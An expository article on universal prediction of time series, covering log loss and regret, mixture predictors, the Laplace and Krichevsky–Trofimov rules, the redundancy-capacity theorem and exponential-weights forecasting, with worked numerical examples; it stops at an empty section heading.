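# Universal prediction of time series: guarantees without background knowledge and the length of the learning period

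## What does it mean to predict a series without background knowledge?

Universal prediction is the study of forecasting rules that start with no knowledge of the process behind a series but, in the long run, forecast about as well as someone who has that knowledge. A meteorologist can use physics and an economist can use a model of demand, but a universal predictor has only the record of past outcomes. The subject overlaps with information theory, probability and statistics. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998), a survey of the field, opens with its two basic questions: whether the future of a sequence can be predicted from its past and, if so, how well.

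Every guarantee in the field compares a predictor's average loss over a long series with that of a benchmark, so its meaning depends heavily on the benchmark. The benchmark is either a forecaster who knows the true process or the best of a stated set of rival predictors. The guarantee does not cover any single forecast.

### Forecasts and losses

Outcomes arrive one at a time, and the forecaster predicts each one after seeing all the earlier ones. When the outcome appears, the forecaster incurs a loss, a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Most of the theory uses one of three losses.

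- **Mistakes.** The forecaster names the next outcome and pays 1 for each error. Guesses of 1, 1, 0, 1 against outcomes of 1, 0, 0, 1 cost 1 in total, or 0.25 on average.
- **Squared error.** The forecaster names a number and pays the square of the miss. Forecasts of 18 and 21 degrees for two days that both reach 20 cost 4 and 1, or 2.5 on average.
- **Log loss.** The forecaster gives a probability to every possible outcome and pays minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in bits. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain 1/2 pays 1 bit, and one who gave it 1/4 pays 2 bits.

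Log loss is the most studied loss in the literature, partly because logarithms turn products of probabilities into sums. It also has a property that only particular losses have, as Merhav and Feder note: the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the true probability. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 3/4. A forecaster who knows this and reports 3/4 before every toss has an average log loss of 0.811 bits per toss, while one who reports 1/2 has a log loss of exactly 1 bit per toss. The second forecaster's redundancy, meaning its expected log loss in excess of that of a forecaster who knows the true process, is 0.189 bits per toss, or 189 bits over a thousand tosses.

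Regret is the corresponding quantity when there may be no true process. It is the total loss of a predictor minus the total loss of whichever member of a comparison class did best on the same data, as judged in hindsight. Suppose the outcomes are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the comparison class has two members, "always 0" and "always 1". The better member makes one mistake, so a predictor that makes three has a regret of 2. A universal predictor's total regret or redundancy may keep growing forever, provided that it grows more slowly than the number of outcomes. An excess of 100 mistakes after 10,000 outcomes is an average excess of 1%, and if the excess grows like the square root of the number of outcomes, the average falls to 0.1% after a million.

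### Random processes

When the theory assumes a random process, it usually assumes a stationary one, whose probabilities do not change over time. This excludes series with trends. In a stationary model of the weather, the chance of two wet days followed by a dry one is the same next week as ten years from now.

An ergodic process is a stationary process in which long-run frequencies along one series equal the probabilities. If someone picks at random one of two coins, with heads probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and then tosses that coin forever, the process is stationary but not ergodic. Before the pick, the chance of heads on any toss is 1/2, but the long-run frequency of heads in any one series will be either 0.9 or 0.1.

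The Markov order of a process is the number of most recent outcomes on which the next outcome's probability depends. Coin tosses have order 0. Many simple processes have no finite order. Morvai and Weiss (2007) give an example in *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series*. Two 0s follow each 1. After that, the next outcome is 1 or 0 with equal probability if the current run of 0s has even length, and 0 if the length is odd. To forecast correctly, one must know whether the length is even or odd, and since runs can be arbitrarily long, no fixed number of past outcomes is always enough.

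The entropy rate is the lowest average log loss per outcome that any forecaster can reach on a given stationary process. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), approximated it by giving the forecaster more and more of the preceding text. With 26 equally likely letters, the loss would be 4.70 bits per letter. Knowing how common each letter is lowers it to 4.14 bits, knowing the previous letter as well lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. More context can never raise an ideal forecaster's average loss, so the loss approaches a limit, which is the entropy rate.

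### Why something has to be limited

No rule can predict every series. For any deterministic rule that forecasts a 0 or a 1, we can construct a series on which it is wrong every time by making each outcome the opposite of what the rule forecasts from the earlier outcomes. Restricting the data to orderly series does not solve the problem. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that if the rule is a computer program, a program only slightly longer can generate the bad series by running the rule and flipping its output, so every simple rule fails on some simple series.

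Probability forecasts do no better without assumptions. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, considers a series in which each outcome is the one to which the forecaster gave the smaller probability. The forecaster's loss is then at least 1 bit per outcome, which a person with no information can match by always answering 1/2. A useful guarantee therefore needs a limit either on the processes that might produce the data or on the other predictors whose performance the predictor has to match.

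The probabilistic setting limits the processes. It assumes that a random process in a stated class produces the series, and the benchmark is a forecaster who knows which process it is. The individual-sequence setting, which Merhav and Feder call deterministic, limits the rival forecasters instead. It treats the series as a fixed list of outcomes with no probability law, and the benchmark is the best member of a comparison class. Ryabko describes both settings in terms of processes by treating a fixed list as a process that produces that list with certainty. The important distinction is then whether the stated class contains the process that produces the series, which he calls the realizable case, or only supplies the rival forecasters.

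The rivals must be limited even though the data are not. For any series, there is a predictor that has the whole series stored in advance and never errs. If such predictors counted as rivals, the target would be zero loss on every series, which the reversal argument has already shown to be impossible. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, therefore limit the rivals to finite-state predictors, machines whose memory can be in only a fixed number of states. An important special case is the Markov predictor, which uses only the last few outcomes, called the context.

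The rivals must be restricted enough for a guarantee to be possible. Ziv and Merhav (2005), in *On context-tree prediction of individual sequences*, allowed the number of contexts that the rivals can distinguish to grow with the length of the series. A predictor can match the best rival on every series if this number grows more slowly than the length, but not if it grows in proportion to it. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, finds a similar boundary in terms of computation. No computable predictor can compete with every computable predictor on every series, but one can compete with all the primitive-recursive ones, which are roughly the programs that fix how many times each loop will run before the loop starts. This huge class includes programs far too slow to run in practice.

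A deterministic rule can do badly even against rivals as weak as "always 0" and "always 1". For every deterministic rule, there is a series on which it is always wrong, while at least one of the two constant guesses is wrong at most half the time. A forecaster can avoid this by computing a probability from the past and drawing its guess at random with that probability, so that a series fixed in advance cannot be the reverse of its guesses. Randomizing only to break ties is not enough. Feder and colleagues consider a rule that guesses whichever symbol has appeared more often so far and flips a fair coin when the counts are equal. On the series 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the counts are equal before every 0, so the rule is wrong half the time there, and 0 is ahead before every 1, so the rule is always wrong there. Overall, it is wrong 75% of the time, against 50% for either constant guess. Feder and colleagues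 fix this by smoothly lowering the probability of guessing the leading symbol to 1/2 as the counts approach balance.

A predictor can also meet its guarantee against a comparison class and still be useless. *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (Merhav, 2024) describes the counting sequence, which lists all binary strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on) without separators. A very short program can generate it, but no finite-state machine can compress it. Feder and colleagues proved that finite-state machines cannot predict a series they cannot compress, so even the best finite-state predictor errs half the time on this one. A universal predictor for that class may also err half the time and have negligible regret, while anyone who spots the pattern makes no mistakes.

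### Three levels of universality

How much a guarantee can promise depends on how rich the stated class is, and Merhav and Feder distinguish three levels.

The lowest level is an indexed family, in which a number or a short list of numbers identifies each process. For example, the index for a family of coins of unknown bias is the bias. Such families have universal predictors whose redundancy per outcome tends to zero, often at a calculable rate that holds for all members.

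The next classes are very large, such as the class of all stationary and ergodic processes, which includes Morvai and Weiss's odd-and-even process. Universal predictors also exist for these classes, at least for average log loss, but no single rate of convergence holds for every process in the class. Merhav and Feder call this weak universality. Each process has its own learning period, so a forecaster doesn't know how long the period is without knowing the process.

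A hierarchy of families, such as the processes of Markov order 0, 1, 2 and so on, is a compromise. Each family contains the one before, and together they form a very large class. A scheme that treats them as a single class might converge very slowly. In certain situations, a scheme that uses the hierarchy has a much smaller redundancy, almost as small as if its user had known the right family from the start.

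For individual sequences, the same levels apply to predictors instead of processes: machines with a given number of states, all finite-state machines, and layered collections of them. Merhav describes the history of the field as a move towards more general classes, and notes that convergence to the entropy rate is slower for them.

### Forecasting, compression and betting

Under log loss, forecasting is the same problem as lossless data compression and as dividing money among bets. For example, suppose a forecaster gives the outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 at the first step and 3/4 at every later step, and the outcomes are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. A gambler starts with one dollar and at each step bets all their money, split between the two outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities. The bets are at even money, so a winning stake comes back doubled.

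| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to it | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Total log loss (bits) | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.83 | 3.83 | 4.25 | 4.66 | 5.08 | 5.49 |
| Capital (dollars) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 |

The eight probabilities multiply to 0.0222, and the total log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of that product, or 5.49 bits. A standard coding method gives any string a code word as long as its total log loss, rounded up, so this string takes 6 bits instead of 8. Each step multiplies the gambler's capital by twice the probability given to the outcome, so the final sum is 2⁸ × 0.0222, or 5.70 dollars. The base-2 logarithm of 5.70 is 2.51, which is exactly 8 minus 5.49. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, states the general rule that the number of whole bits the code saves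 is the base-2 logarithm of the gambler's final capital, rounded down.

The receiver can decode the shortened message because it can make the same predictions as the sender. Shannon illustrated this by asking a person to guess an unfamiliar text letter by letter, and the person got 89 of 129 letters right. Suppose we write a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each wrong one. An identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses and could therefore fill in every dash. In practice, two copies of one computer program take the place of the twins. A good code can also be turned into a forecasting method, since the lengths of its code words imply probabilities for the strings.

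The betting side goes back to Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. With the 3/4 coin and even money, a gambler who stakes everything on heads at every toss has the highest expected capital but is almost certain to go broke, because a single tail loses it all. Similarly, a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite log loss. Kelly showed that dividing the capital in proportion to the true probabilities gives the fastest long-run growth among fixed ways of dividing it. His argument relies on the fact that the logarithm of capital adds up over repeated bets. For this coin the growth rate is 0.189 bits per toss, which equals the redundancy of the forecaster who kept saying 1/2, because even-money odds amount to the same forecast.

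A universal predictor for log loss is therefore also a universal compressor and a universal betting scheme. Han and Wu, in *Next-symbol Prediction from Compression*, define redundancy as the excess number of bits compared with the best compressor that knows the source, and they place the next-token prediction of large language models in the same framework. A bettor with a regret of 10 bits finishes with 1/1024 of the best rival's capital, but over a long enough series this makes almost no difference to the growth rate.

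Counting mistakes is a related but separate problem. Tosses of a coin that lands tails 11% of the time can be encoded in about half a bit per toss on average, and the best guesser errs 11% of the time. A series in which every odd-numbered outcome is a fair coin toss and every even-numbered outcome copies the one before also takes half a bit per outcome, but the best guesser errs 25% of the time. Feder and colleagues proved that the two measures agree only when a series is perfectly predictable or completely unpredictable, and that between these extremes each measure sets bounds on the other.

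### Origins

Ryabko begins the history with Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow after five thousand years of sunrises and answered with (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of sunrises in n days. Laplace treated the days as independent trials with a constant unknown probability, an assumption that Ryabko calls obviously wrong and still typical of practice. Shannon's guessing experiments of 1951 tied prediction to entropy. He estimated the entropy of English, given a hundred letters of context, at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii later objected that the 1.3 figure came from a single subject, although a betting estimate that Tune reports for the book Shannon sampled is close to it, at 1.34. In 1975 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether one scheme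 could learn to forecast every stationary ergodic binary process, and Morvai and Weiss credit his questions with prompting thirty years of research. Meanwhile, researchers in data compression were developing universal methods that ran on real machines. Merhav and Feder trace these methods from the pioneering papers of Fittingoff and Davisson, through the Lempel–Ziv algorithms of 1977 and 1978, to the work of Rissanen and Langdon and of Krichevsky and Trofimov in 1981. Descendants of the Lempel–Ziv algorithms still compress ZIP files and GIF images, and in 1992 Feder and colleagues turned the 1978 version into a predictor that asymptotically matches every finite-state machine.

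## How can one predictor do as well as the best in a family?

When we don't know which of several forecasters is best, we can use a mixture predictor, which averages their forecasts and shifts weight towards those that have done better so far. Under log loss, its total loss is never much higher than the best forecaster's, and the proof takes two lines.

### The mixture bound

Suppose K forecasters each give probabilities to every next outcome. Multiplying the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the successive outcomes yields the probability that it gave to the whole series. Choose positive starting weights w₁, ..., w_K that sum to 1. The mixture gives each possible series x the weighted average of these probabilities:

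P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + ... + w_K P_K(x)

No term in the sum is negative, so P(x) is at least w_j P_j(x) for any forecaster j. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of forecaster j + log₂(1/w_j)

With ten equally weighted forecasters, the mixture's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of the best one by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, however long the series is. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, credit this bound for equal weights to a 1988 paper by De Santis, Markowsky and Wegman.

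The mixture forecasts the next outcome with a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster's weight is its starting weight times the probability it gave to the series so far, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. For example, suppose forecaster A always gives the outcome 1 a probability of 3/4, forecaster B always gives it 1/4, and both start with equal weights.

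| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A before the outcome | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Mixture's probability for 1 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.744 | 0.748 |

Each 1 triples the ratio of A's weight to B's, and the 0 divides it by three. Over the eight outcomes, A loses 4.91 bits, B 14.42 and the mixture 5.90. The mixture's regret is 0.998 bits, just under the limit of log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

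The bound is easy to see through the equivalence between forecasting and betting. If a gambler divides a dollar equally among ten fund managers and never moves money between them, the gambler will finish with at least a tenth of what the whole dollar would have become with the best manager. Each forecaster's weight in the mixture corresponds to a manager's current share of the gambler's money.

Ryabko remarks that the bound may take some time to assimilate, because the excess depends only on the starting weight and not on what produced the series. The family can be infinite if its members can be put in a list, since weights such as 1/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th member sum to 1. The excess for the thousandth member is then at most 20 bits. Ray Solomonoff's mixture of all computable processes uses such an infinite family.

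The weights can matter much more when no member of an infinite family predicts the series well forever. In an example of Ryabko's, the k-th member predicts with certainty k 0s followed by only 1s, but the series consists entirely of 0s. After n outcomes, the members that have not yet failed are those with k at least n, and the mixture's total loss is minus the logarithm of their combined starting weight. If the weights are proportional to 1/k², the loss after a thousand outcomes is about 11 bits. If the weights are 1/2ᵏ, the loss is 999 bits, about the same as from giving each outcome a probability of 1/2.

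### Laplace's rule and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule

The coins of unknown bias form a continuous family, which has too many members for each to have a positive weight. A mixture can still spread its weight smoothly over all biases between 0 and 1. Merhav and Feder explain that spreading it evenly gives Laplace's rule from the sunrise problem, which assigns heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. The added constants are necessary because a forecaster who used the plain frequency k/n would give heads a probability of zero after an opening run of tails, and would have an infinite loss when the first head came.

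The regret of Laplace's rule is easy to work out. With evenly spread weights, all n + 1 possible numbers of heads are equally likely, and so are all the orders in which a given number of heads can occur. The best fixed probability in hindsight is k/n. Dividing the probability that this fixed forecast gives to the series by the probability that Laplace's rule gives it, and taking logarithms, yields

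regret = log₂(n + 1) + log₂ B

where B is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n tosses. B cannot exceed 1, so the regret is at most log₂(n + 1) on any series.

For 100 tosses with 70 heads, in any order, the best fixed probability of heads is 0.7, which has a total log loss of 88.1 bits. A coin with that bias lands heads exactly 70 times with probability 0.087, so the regret of Laplace's rule is log₂(101 × 0.087), or about 3.1 bits.

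The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule replaces Laplace's fraction with (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). It is also a mixture, but it weights each bias p in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), known as Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1. Its regret is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits.

Both rules can be compared with the best possible one. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a rule, found by Yuri Shtarkov in 1987, that has the lowest possible worst-case regret for any family. It gives each series of length n a probability proportional to the highest probability that any member of the family gives it. Its regret is then the same on every series. For 100 tosses, the regrets in bits against the best fixed probability are:

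| Heads in 100 tosses | 50 | 70 | 95 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 3.01 | 3.13 | 4.18 | 6.66 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov rule | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.66 | 4.15 |
| Shtarkov's rule | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 |

Lomnitz and Feder (2013), in *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences*, put the redundancy of Laplace's rule at about twice that of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. That holds for the worst case in long series, where the regrets grow like log₂ n and ½ log₂ n respectively. But the worst case for Laplace's rule is a coin that almost always lands the same way. With 70 heads in 100, Laplace's rule does slightly better than both the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule and Shtarkov's. Merhav and Feder note that for smooth families like this one, any weighting that is not close to zero anywhere gives essentially the same leading term, so the weights can be chosen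 to make the forecasts easy to compute. Shtarkov's rule is usually hard to compute, and its user must know n in advance.

*Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1998) explains the term ½ log₂ n with an argument from Jorma Rissanen's work. Because n tosses determine a coin's bias only to within about 1/√n, a grid of about √n biases is nearly as good as the full continuous range. The mixture bound for √n equally weighted forecasters is log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n. For 100 tosses, the grid has about ten biases and the bound is about 3.3 bits, the same as for any other ten forecasters. With d parameters, the grid has about n^(d/2) points and the regret is about (d/2) log₂ n. For most such families, no predictor can achieve a smaller leading term.

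The regret depends on the number of parameters, not on how far back the forecasters look. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example in which each forecaster averages all past outcomes, with weights that decline steadily with age at a rate set by a single parameter. If no forecaster may give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, the regret is still only about half the logarithm of n, plus smaller terms.

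A plain mixture can have many times the regret of the best rule. For example, a family might contain two forecasters, one that always gives 1 a probability of 1/2 and one that always gives it 1/2 + 1/(2n). On a series of n 0s, the equal mixture has a regret of about 0.55 bits, however large n is, while the regret of Shtarkov's rule tends to zero as n grows. The ratio of the two regrets is therefore unbounded, but the mixture still loses only about half a bit over the whole series.

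### How rich is a family?

If some process in the family produces the data, the redundancy-capacity theorem states that the lowest worst-case redundancy a forecaster can achieve over n outcomes equals the capacity of the family. To define the capacity, suppose someone picks a process from the family at random, with known weights, and shows us n outcomes. The mutual information measures, in bits, how much we learn from the outcomes about which process was picked. The capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of weights can give. A forecaster achieves the lowest worst-case redundancy by mixing the processes with the weights that give this maximum.

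The reason is that, for any weights, the mixture with those weights has the lowest average redundancy of all predictors, and this average equals the mutual information. A predictor's worst-case redundancy can't be lower than its average, so no predictor can guarantee a redundancy below the capacity. With the weights that maximize the mutual information, every process with positive weight has the same redundancy and no other process has more, so the mixture's worst case is no higher than its average.

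Merhav and Feder credit the theorem first to Robert Gallager, and then to independent work by Lee Davisson and Alberto Leon-Garcia, by Boris Ryabko (not the Daniil Ryabko who wrote on mixture predictors), and by others. The word "capacity" comes from communication theory, where the same quantity is the number of bits a noisy channel can carry. Here the message is the identity of the process, and the channel's output is the series.

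Capacity measures a family's richness by how many of its processes can be told apart from the data. If one can almost always identify which of N processes produced the data, the capacity is close to log₂ N and the mixture bound for equal weights is nearly exact. If all N processes are identical, the capacity is zero. Two coins with heads probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 are hard to tell apart after 100 tosses, so their capacity is less than 0.01 bits. After a million tosses, it is close to 1 bit.

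Once the data can distinguish the processes, the distance between them hardly matters. In one of Merhav and Feder's examples, one process produces only 0s and the other only 1s. Each would have an infinite log loss on the other's output. The capacity is still only 1 bit, because an equal mixture of the two has a loss of 1 bit on the first outcome and almost nothing afterwards.

A family has a universal predictor if its capacity grows more slowly than n. Daniil Ryabko shows how to build one without knowing n in advance, with an extra loss of the order of log n bits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the binary series that contain only 0s from some point on can be put in a list, so a mixture has a finite total loss on each of them, although no single limit applies to them all. Their first n outcomes can be anything, so the capacity for n outcomes is n bits, the maximum.

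Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound the regret on individual series for a family between the coins and this extreme. Each forecaster in the family ignores past outcomes and follows a fixed schedule in which the probability of the outcome 1 never decreases. No short list of parameters describes all such schedules. The best regret is at most of the order of n^(1/3) times a power of log n. This is far more than for the coins, but the regret per outcome still goes to zero as n grows.

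### From log loss to other losses

People often want to choose an action rather than state a probability. A natural method is to treat the mixture's probabilities as true and take the action with the lowest expected loss. Merhav and Feder show that, for this method, a redundancy guarantee under log loss carries over to any loss between zero and a maximum L.

1. Let d be the sum, over all possible next outcomes, of the absolute differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. The chosen action has an expected loss at most L × d higher than the best action.
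2. Pinsker's inequality limits d. If the mixture's expected excess log loss at this step is D bits, then d is at most √(2 ln 2 × D).
3. The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. So if the redundancy over n outcomes is R bits, the average excess loss is at most L√(2 ln 2 × R/n).

The square root makes the rate worse. For 10,000 tosses of a coin, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule has a redundancy of at most 7.6 bits, or 0.00076 bits per toss. If we use its forecasts to guess heads or tails, we know only that the average number of mistakes exceeds the minimum by at most 0.033 per toss, or about 325 in total. Making the per-toss bound ten times smaller would take over a hundred times as many tosses.

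A small error in a probability adds very little log loss but can still change the action taken. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.51 and the forecast is 0.49. The excess log loss is 0.00115 bits, while guessing tails instead of heads raises the error rate by 0.02. If the probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, the excess log loss is a hundred times smaller, but the rise in the error rate is only ten times smaller.

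For many processes the bound is very loose. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a guesser always names the side that has come up more often, flipping a fair coin to settle ties. Over an unlimited number of tosses, the guesser makes on average only 1.25 more mistakes than someone who knows the bias, because heads soon takes a permanent lead and both then always guess heads. Merhav and Feder give a similar warning for squared error. Certain universal linear predictors have an average excess loss of the order of (log n)/n, while the bound is of the order of the square root of that, which is much larger for long sequences.

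### Why guesses must be random

The mixture bound and the regret bounds for the Laplace and Krichevsky–Trofimov rules hold for every individual series. The argument from Pinsker's inequality does not apply to every series, because it compares forecasts with the true probabilities, which may not exist. Without true probabilities, good probability forecasts can lead to very bad guesses.

On the series 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 103.0 bits over 100 outcomes, only 3.0 more than the best fixed probability of 1/2. But guessing whichever symbol the rule makes more likely amounts to majority guessing, which is wrong 75% of the time here. Always guessing the same symbol is wrong only 50% of the time. The rule's forecasts are all close to 1/2, so which side of 1/2 they fall on barely affects the log loss, but it determines the guess.

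Lomnitz and Feder conclude that no deterministic way of assigning probabilities, including those of Laplace and of Krichevsky and Trofimov, can be adequate for both log loss and guessing. Any such method leads to deterministic guesses, and for any deterministic way of guessing there is a series on which every guess is wrong.

Feder and colleagues randomize the guess when the forecast falls within a range around 1/2, and this range narrows in proportion to 1/√t after t outcomes. Over n outcomes, their guesser makes on average at most √(n + 1) + ½ more mistakes than the better constant guess, or about 32 more when n is 1,000. It does worst on a series that alternates between 0 and 1 for a time and then consists entirely of one symbol.

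No guesser can do fundamentally better than this. If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, any guesser errs half the time on average. The better of the two constant guesses, chosen in hindsight, makes on average about 0.4√n fewer mistakes, or about 13 fewer in a thousand tosses, because the numbers of heads and tails are rarely equal. Every guesser therefore has regret at least this large on some series.

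Lomnitz and Feder's method works for many losses at once. It adds a random number to the count of each symbol, converts the counts into probabilities and takes the action that would be best under these probabilities. The average regret against the best fixed action tends to zero for log loss and for every bounded loss. This generality makes the bound weaker. For guessing a binary series of 1,000 outcomes, it allows about 250 more mistakes than the best fixed guess makes. Lomnitz and Feder see their result as a partial justification for using past frequencies to predict the future, since it does not assume that the future will resemble the past. However, the guarantee is only relative to the best fixed action.

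### Exponential weights

The same idea works for competing with any K forecasters, whether they are constant guesses, complicated programs or people. *A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series* (Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai, 1999) uses a version due to Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi. Every forecaster starts with a weight of 1, and each mistake multiplies that forecaster's weight by e^(−η), where η > 0 is the learning rate. At each step the algorithm guesses 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by forecasters who guess 1.

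The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at K. If the best forecaster makes M mistakes in n outcomes, its final weight is e^(−ηM), so the final W is at least that.

Now let q be the share of the weight that belongs to forecasters who are wrong at a given step. This is also the probability that the algorithm's own guess is wrong. The step multiplies W by 1 − q + q e^(−η), and a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding states that the natural logarithm of this factor is at most −ηq + η²/8. Let Q be the sum of q over all n steps, which is the algorithm's expected number of mistakes. Adding up the logarithms gives

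−ηM ≤ ln K − ηQ + nη²/8

and rearranging gives

Q ≤ M + (ln K)/η + nη/8

A high learning rate makes the second term small and the third large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K / n), which makes them equal, and the bound becomes

Q ≤ M + √((n ln K)/2)

With 10 forecasters and 1,000 outcomes, the algorithm makes at most about 34 more mistakes on average than the best forecaster. The learning rate is 0.136, so each mistake lowers a forecaster's weight by about 13%. If the best forecaster errs 200 times, the algorithm errs at most about 234 times on average, whatever the series. For 100,000 outcomes, the limit on extra mistakes is about 339, or 0.34% of the total. The limit grows slowly as forecasters are added, because it depends only on the logarithm of their number. With a million forecasters, the limit for 1,000 outcomes rises from 34 to 83.

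The bound applies to the average over the algorithm's random choices, but a single run is unlikely to differ much from that average. By another of Hoeffding's inequalities, the chance that the number of mistakes in 1,000 outcomes differs from its average by more than 50 is below 1.4%. The learning rate depends on n, which the user may not know, so Györfi and colleagues reset all the weights whenever the number of outcomes reaches a power of two. For a fixed set of forecasters, this makes the bound at most about 3.4 times as large.

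Mixture predictors are a special case of exponential weights. If η is 1 and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome, then multiplying the forecaster's weight by e^(−loss) multiplies it by that probability, as in Bayes' rule. Under this log loss the regret stays below ln K however large n is, whereas the regret bound for mistakes grows with √n.

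Haussler and colleagues show that most of the usual losses belong to one of these two types. For log loss and squared error, the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee against K arbitrary forecasters is proportional to ln K and does not depend on the length n of the series. With ten forecasters, the total regret under squared error can be kept to about 1.15. For the absolute difference between a forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, which is the error probability of a randomized guess, the smallest guaranteed regret grows like √(n ln K).

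The difference comes from how the penalty grows with the size of the error. Suppose two equally weighted forecasters disagree completely, one predicting 0 and the other 1. Under squared error, one loses 1 and the other loses nothing, so their average loss is 1/2. A forecast of 1/2 loses only 1/4, whether the outcome is 0 or 1. This gain from averaging the forecasts offsets the extra loss from not knowing which forecaster to trust. A guesser who picks one of the two at random gets no such gain, because the expected loss is 1/2, the same as the forecasters' average.

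### When the true process is outside the family

A mixture can match every member of a list, but a mixture over a family may not be the best way to use that family, especially if the family is too large to list. Ryabko has two results on this question under log loss, one in favor of mixtures and one against.

The first result is for the realizable case, in which a process in the family produces the data. For any family of processes and any predictor, there is a mixture of a list of processes from the family whose redundancy is at most about 8 log₂ n bits higher than that predictor's, for every process in the family and every number of outcomes n. For a million outcomes this is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per outcome. Mixtures are therefore enough to get the best possible long-run average. Merhav and Feder report that, when the length of the series is known in advance, some mixture is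 at least as good as the given predictor for every process in the family.

Ryabko's theorem holds for any family, even when no predictor can bring the average redundancy to zero. One example is the family of all fixed series in which the share of 1s tends to 1/3. A forecaster who always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 loses 0.918 bits per outcome on each of them, and no predictor can guarantee less. A mixture of processes from the family does equally well, although each of these processes gives a probability of one to a single series and zero to every other. The mixture works because there are only finitely many strings of any given length, so for each length it can include enough series to match the beginning of every series in the family.

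The proof of the general theorem uses the same idea of covering the possible strings of each length with a limited number of processes. It shows that a good mixture exists but doesn't give an algorithm for finding it. Ryabko also proves that no constant can replace the term 8 log₂ n for every family, though the term actually needed might grow much more slowly.

The second result covers the case where the process that produces the data may be outside the family, and the family serves only as a set of predictors to compare against. In this case, every mixture over the family can fail even though another predictor succeeds. Ryabko's example uses series of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s tends to a fixed value, say 11%. Each series has its own forecaster, which gives 1 a probability of 11% as long as the outcomes match its series. After the first mismatch, it always predicts a third symbol,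 2, with certainty.

Each forecaster loses about half a bit per outcome on its own series. A single predictor can do as well as each of them on every series by combining a constant forecast of 11% with a small allowance for series that end in 2s. A mixture of the forecasters cannot, because it has to divide its weight among the forecasters that match the roughly 2^(n/2) plausible strings of length n. On a typical series, the weight of the forecasters that still match therefore shrinks by half a bit per outcome. These forecasters lose another half bit per outcome themselves, so the mixture loses about 1 bit per outcome, the same as a forecaster who always gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities.

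Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a family large enough to contain the true process, even if the average redundancy then cannot vanish, because otherwise any combination of its members may be useless. However, the example is contrived, and the failure cannot occur in a family whose members can be listed. Every collection of computer programs can be listed, so the mixture bound applies when forecasting programs are combined. A milder version of the problem arises in practice. The bound log₂ K is worthless when it is as large as the number of outcomes being predicted, and a thousand yes-or-no choices in the design of a forecaster already give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forecasters and a bound of 1,000 bits.

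A third case lies between these two. The true process may be outside the family, but at least one member learns to predict it, meaning that the member's average redundancy tends to zero. If some single predictor succeeds on every process that at least one member can learn, then a mixture over the family also succeeds on all of them.

The distinction matters more for some families than for others. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* (Ryabko, 2010) shows that some predictor has vanishing average regret against all processes of finite Markov order, whatever produces the data. No predictor achieves this against all stationary processes, even though some predictors can learn any stationary process that generates the data.

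## What if the length of the relevant past is unknown?

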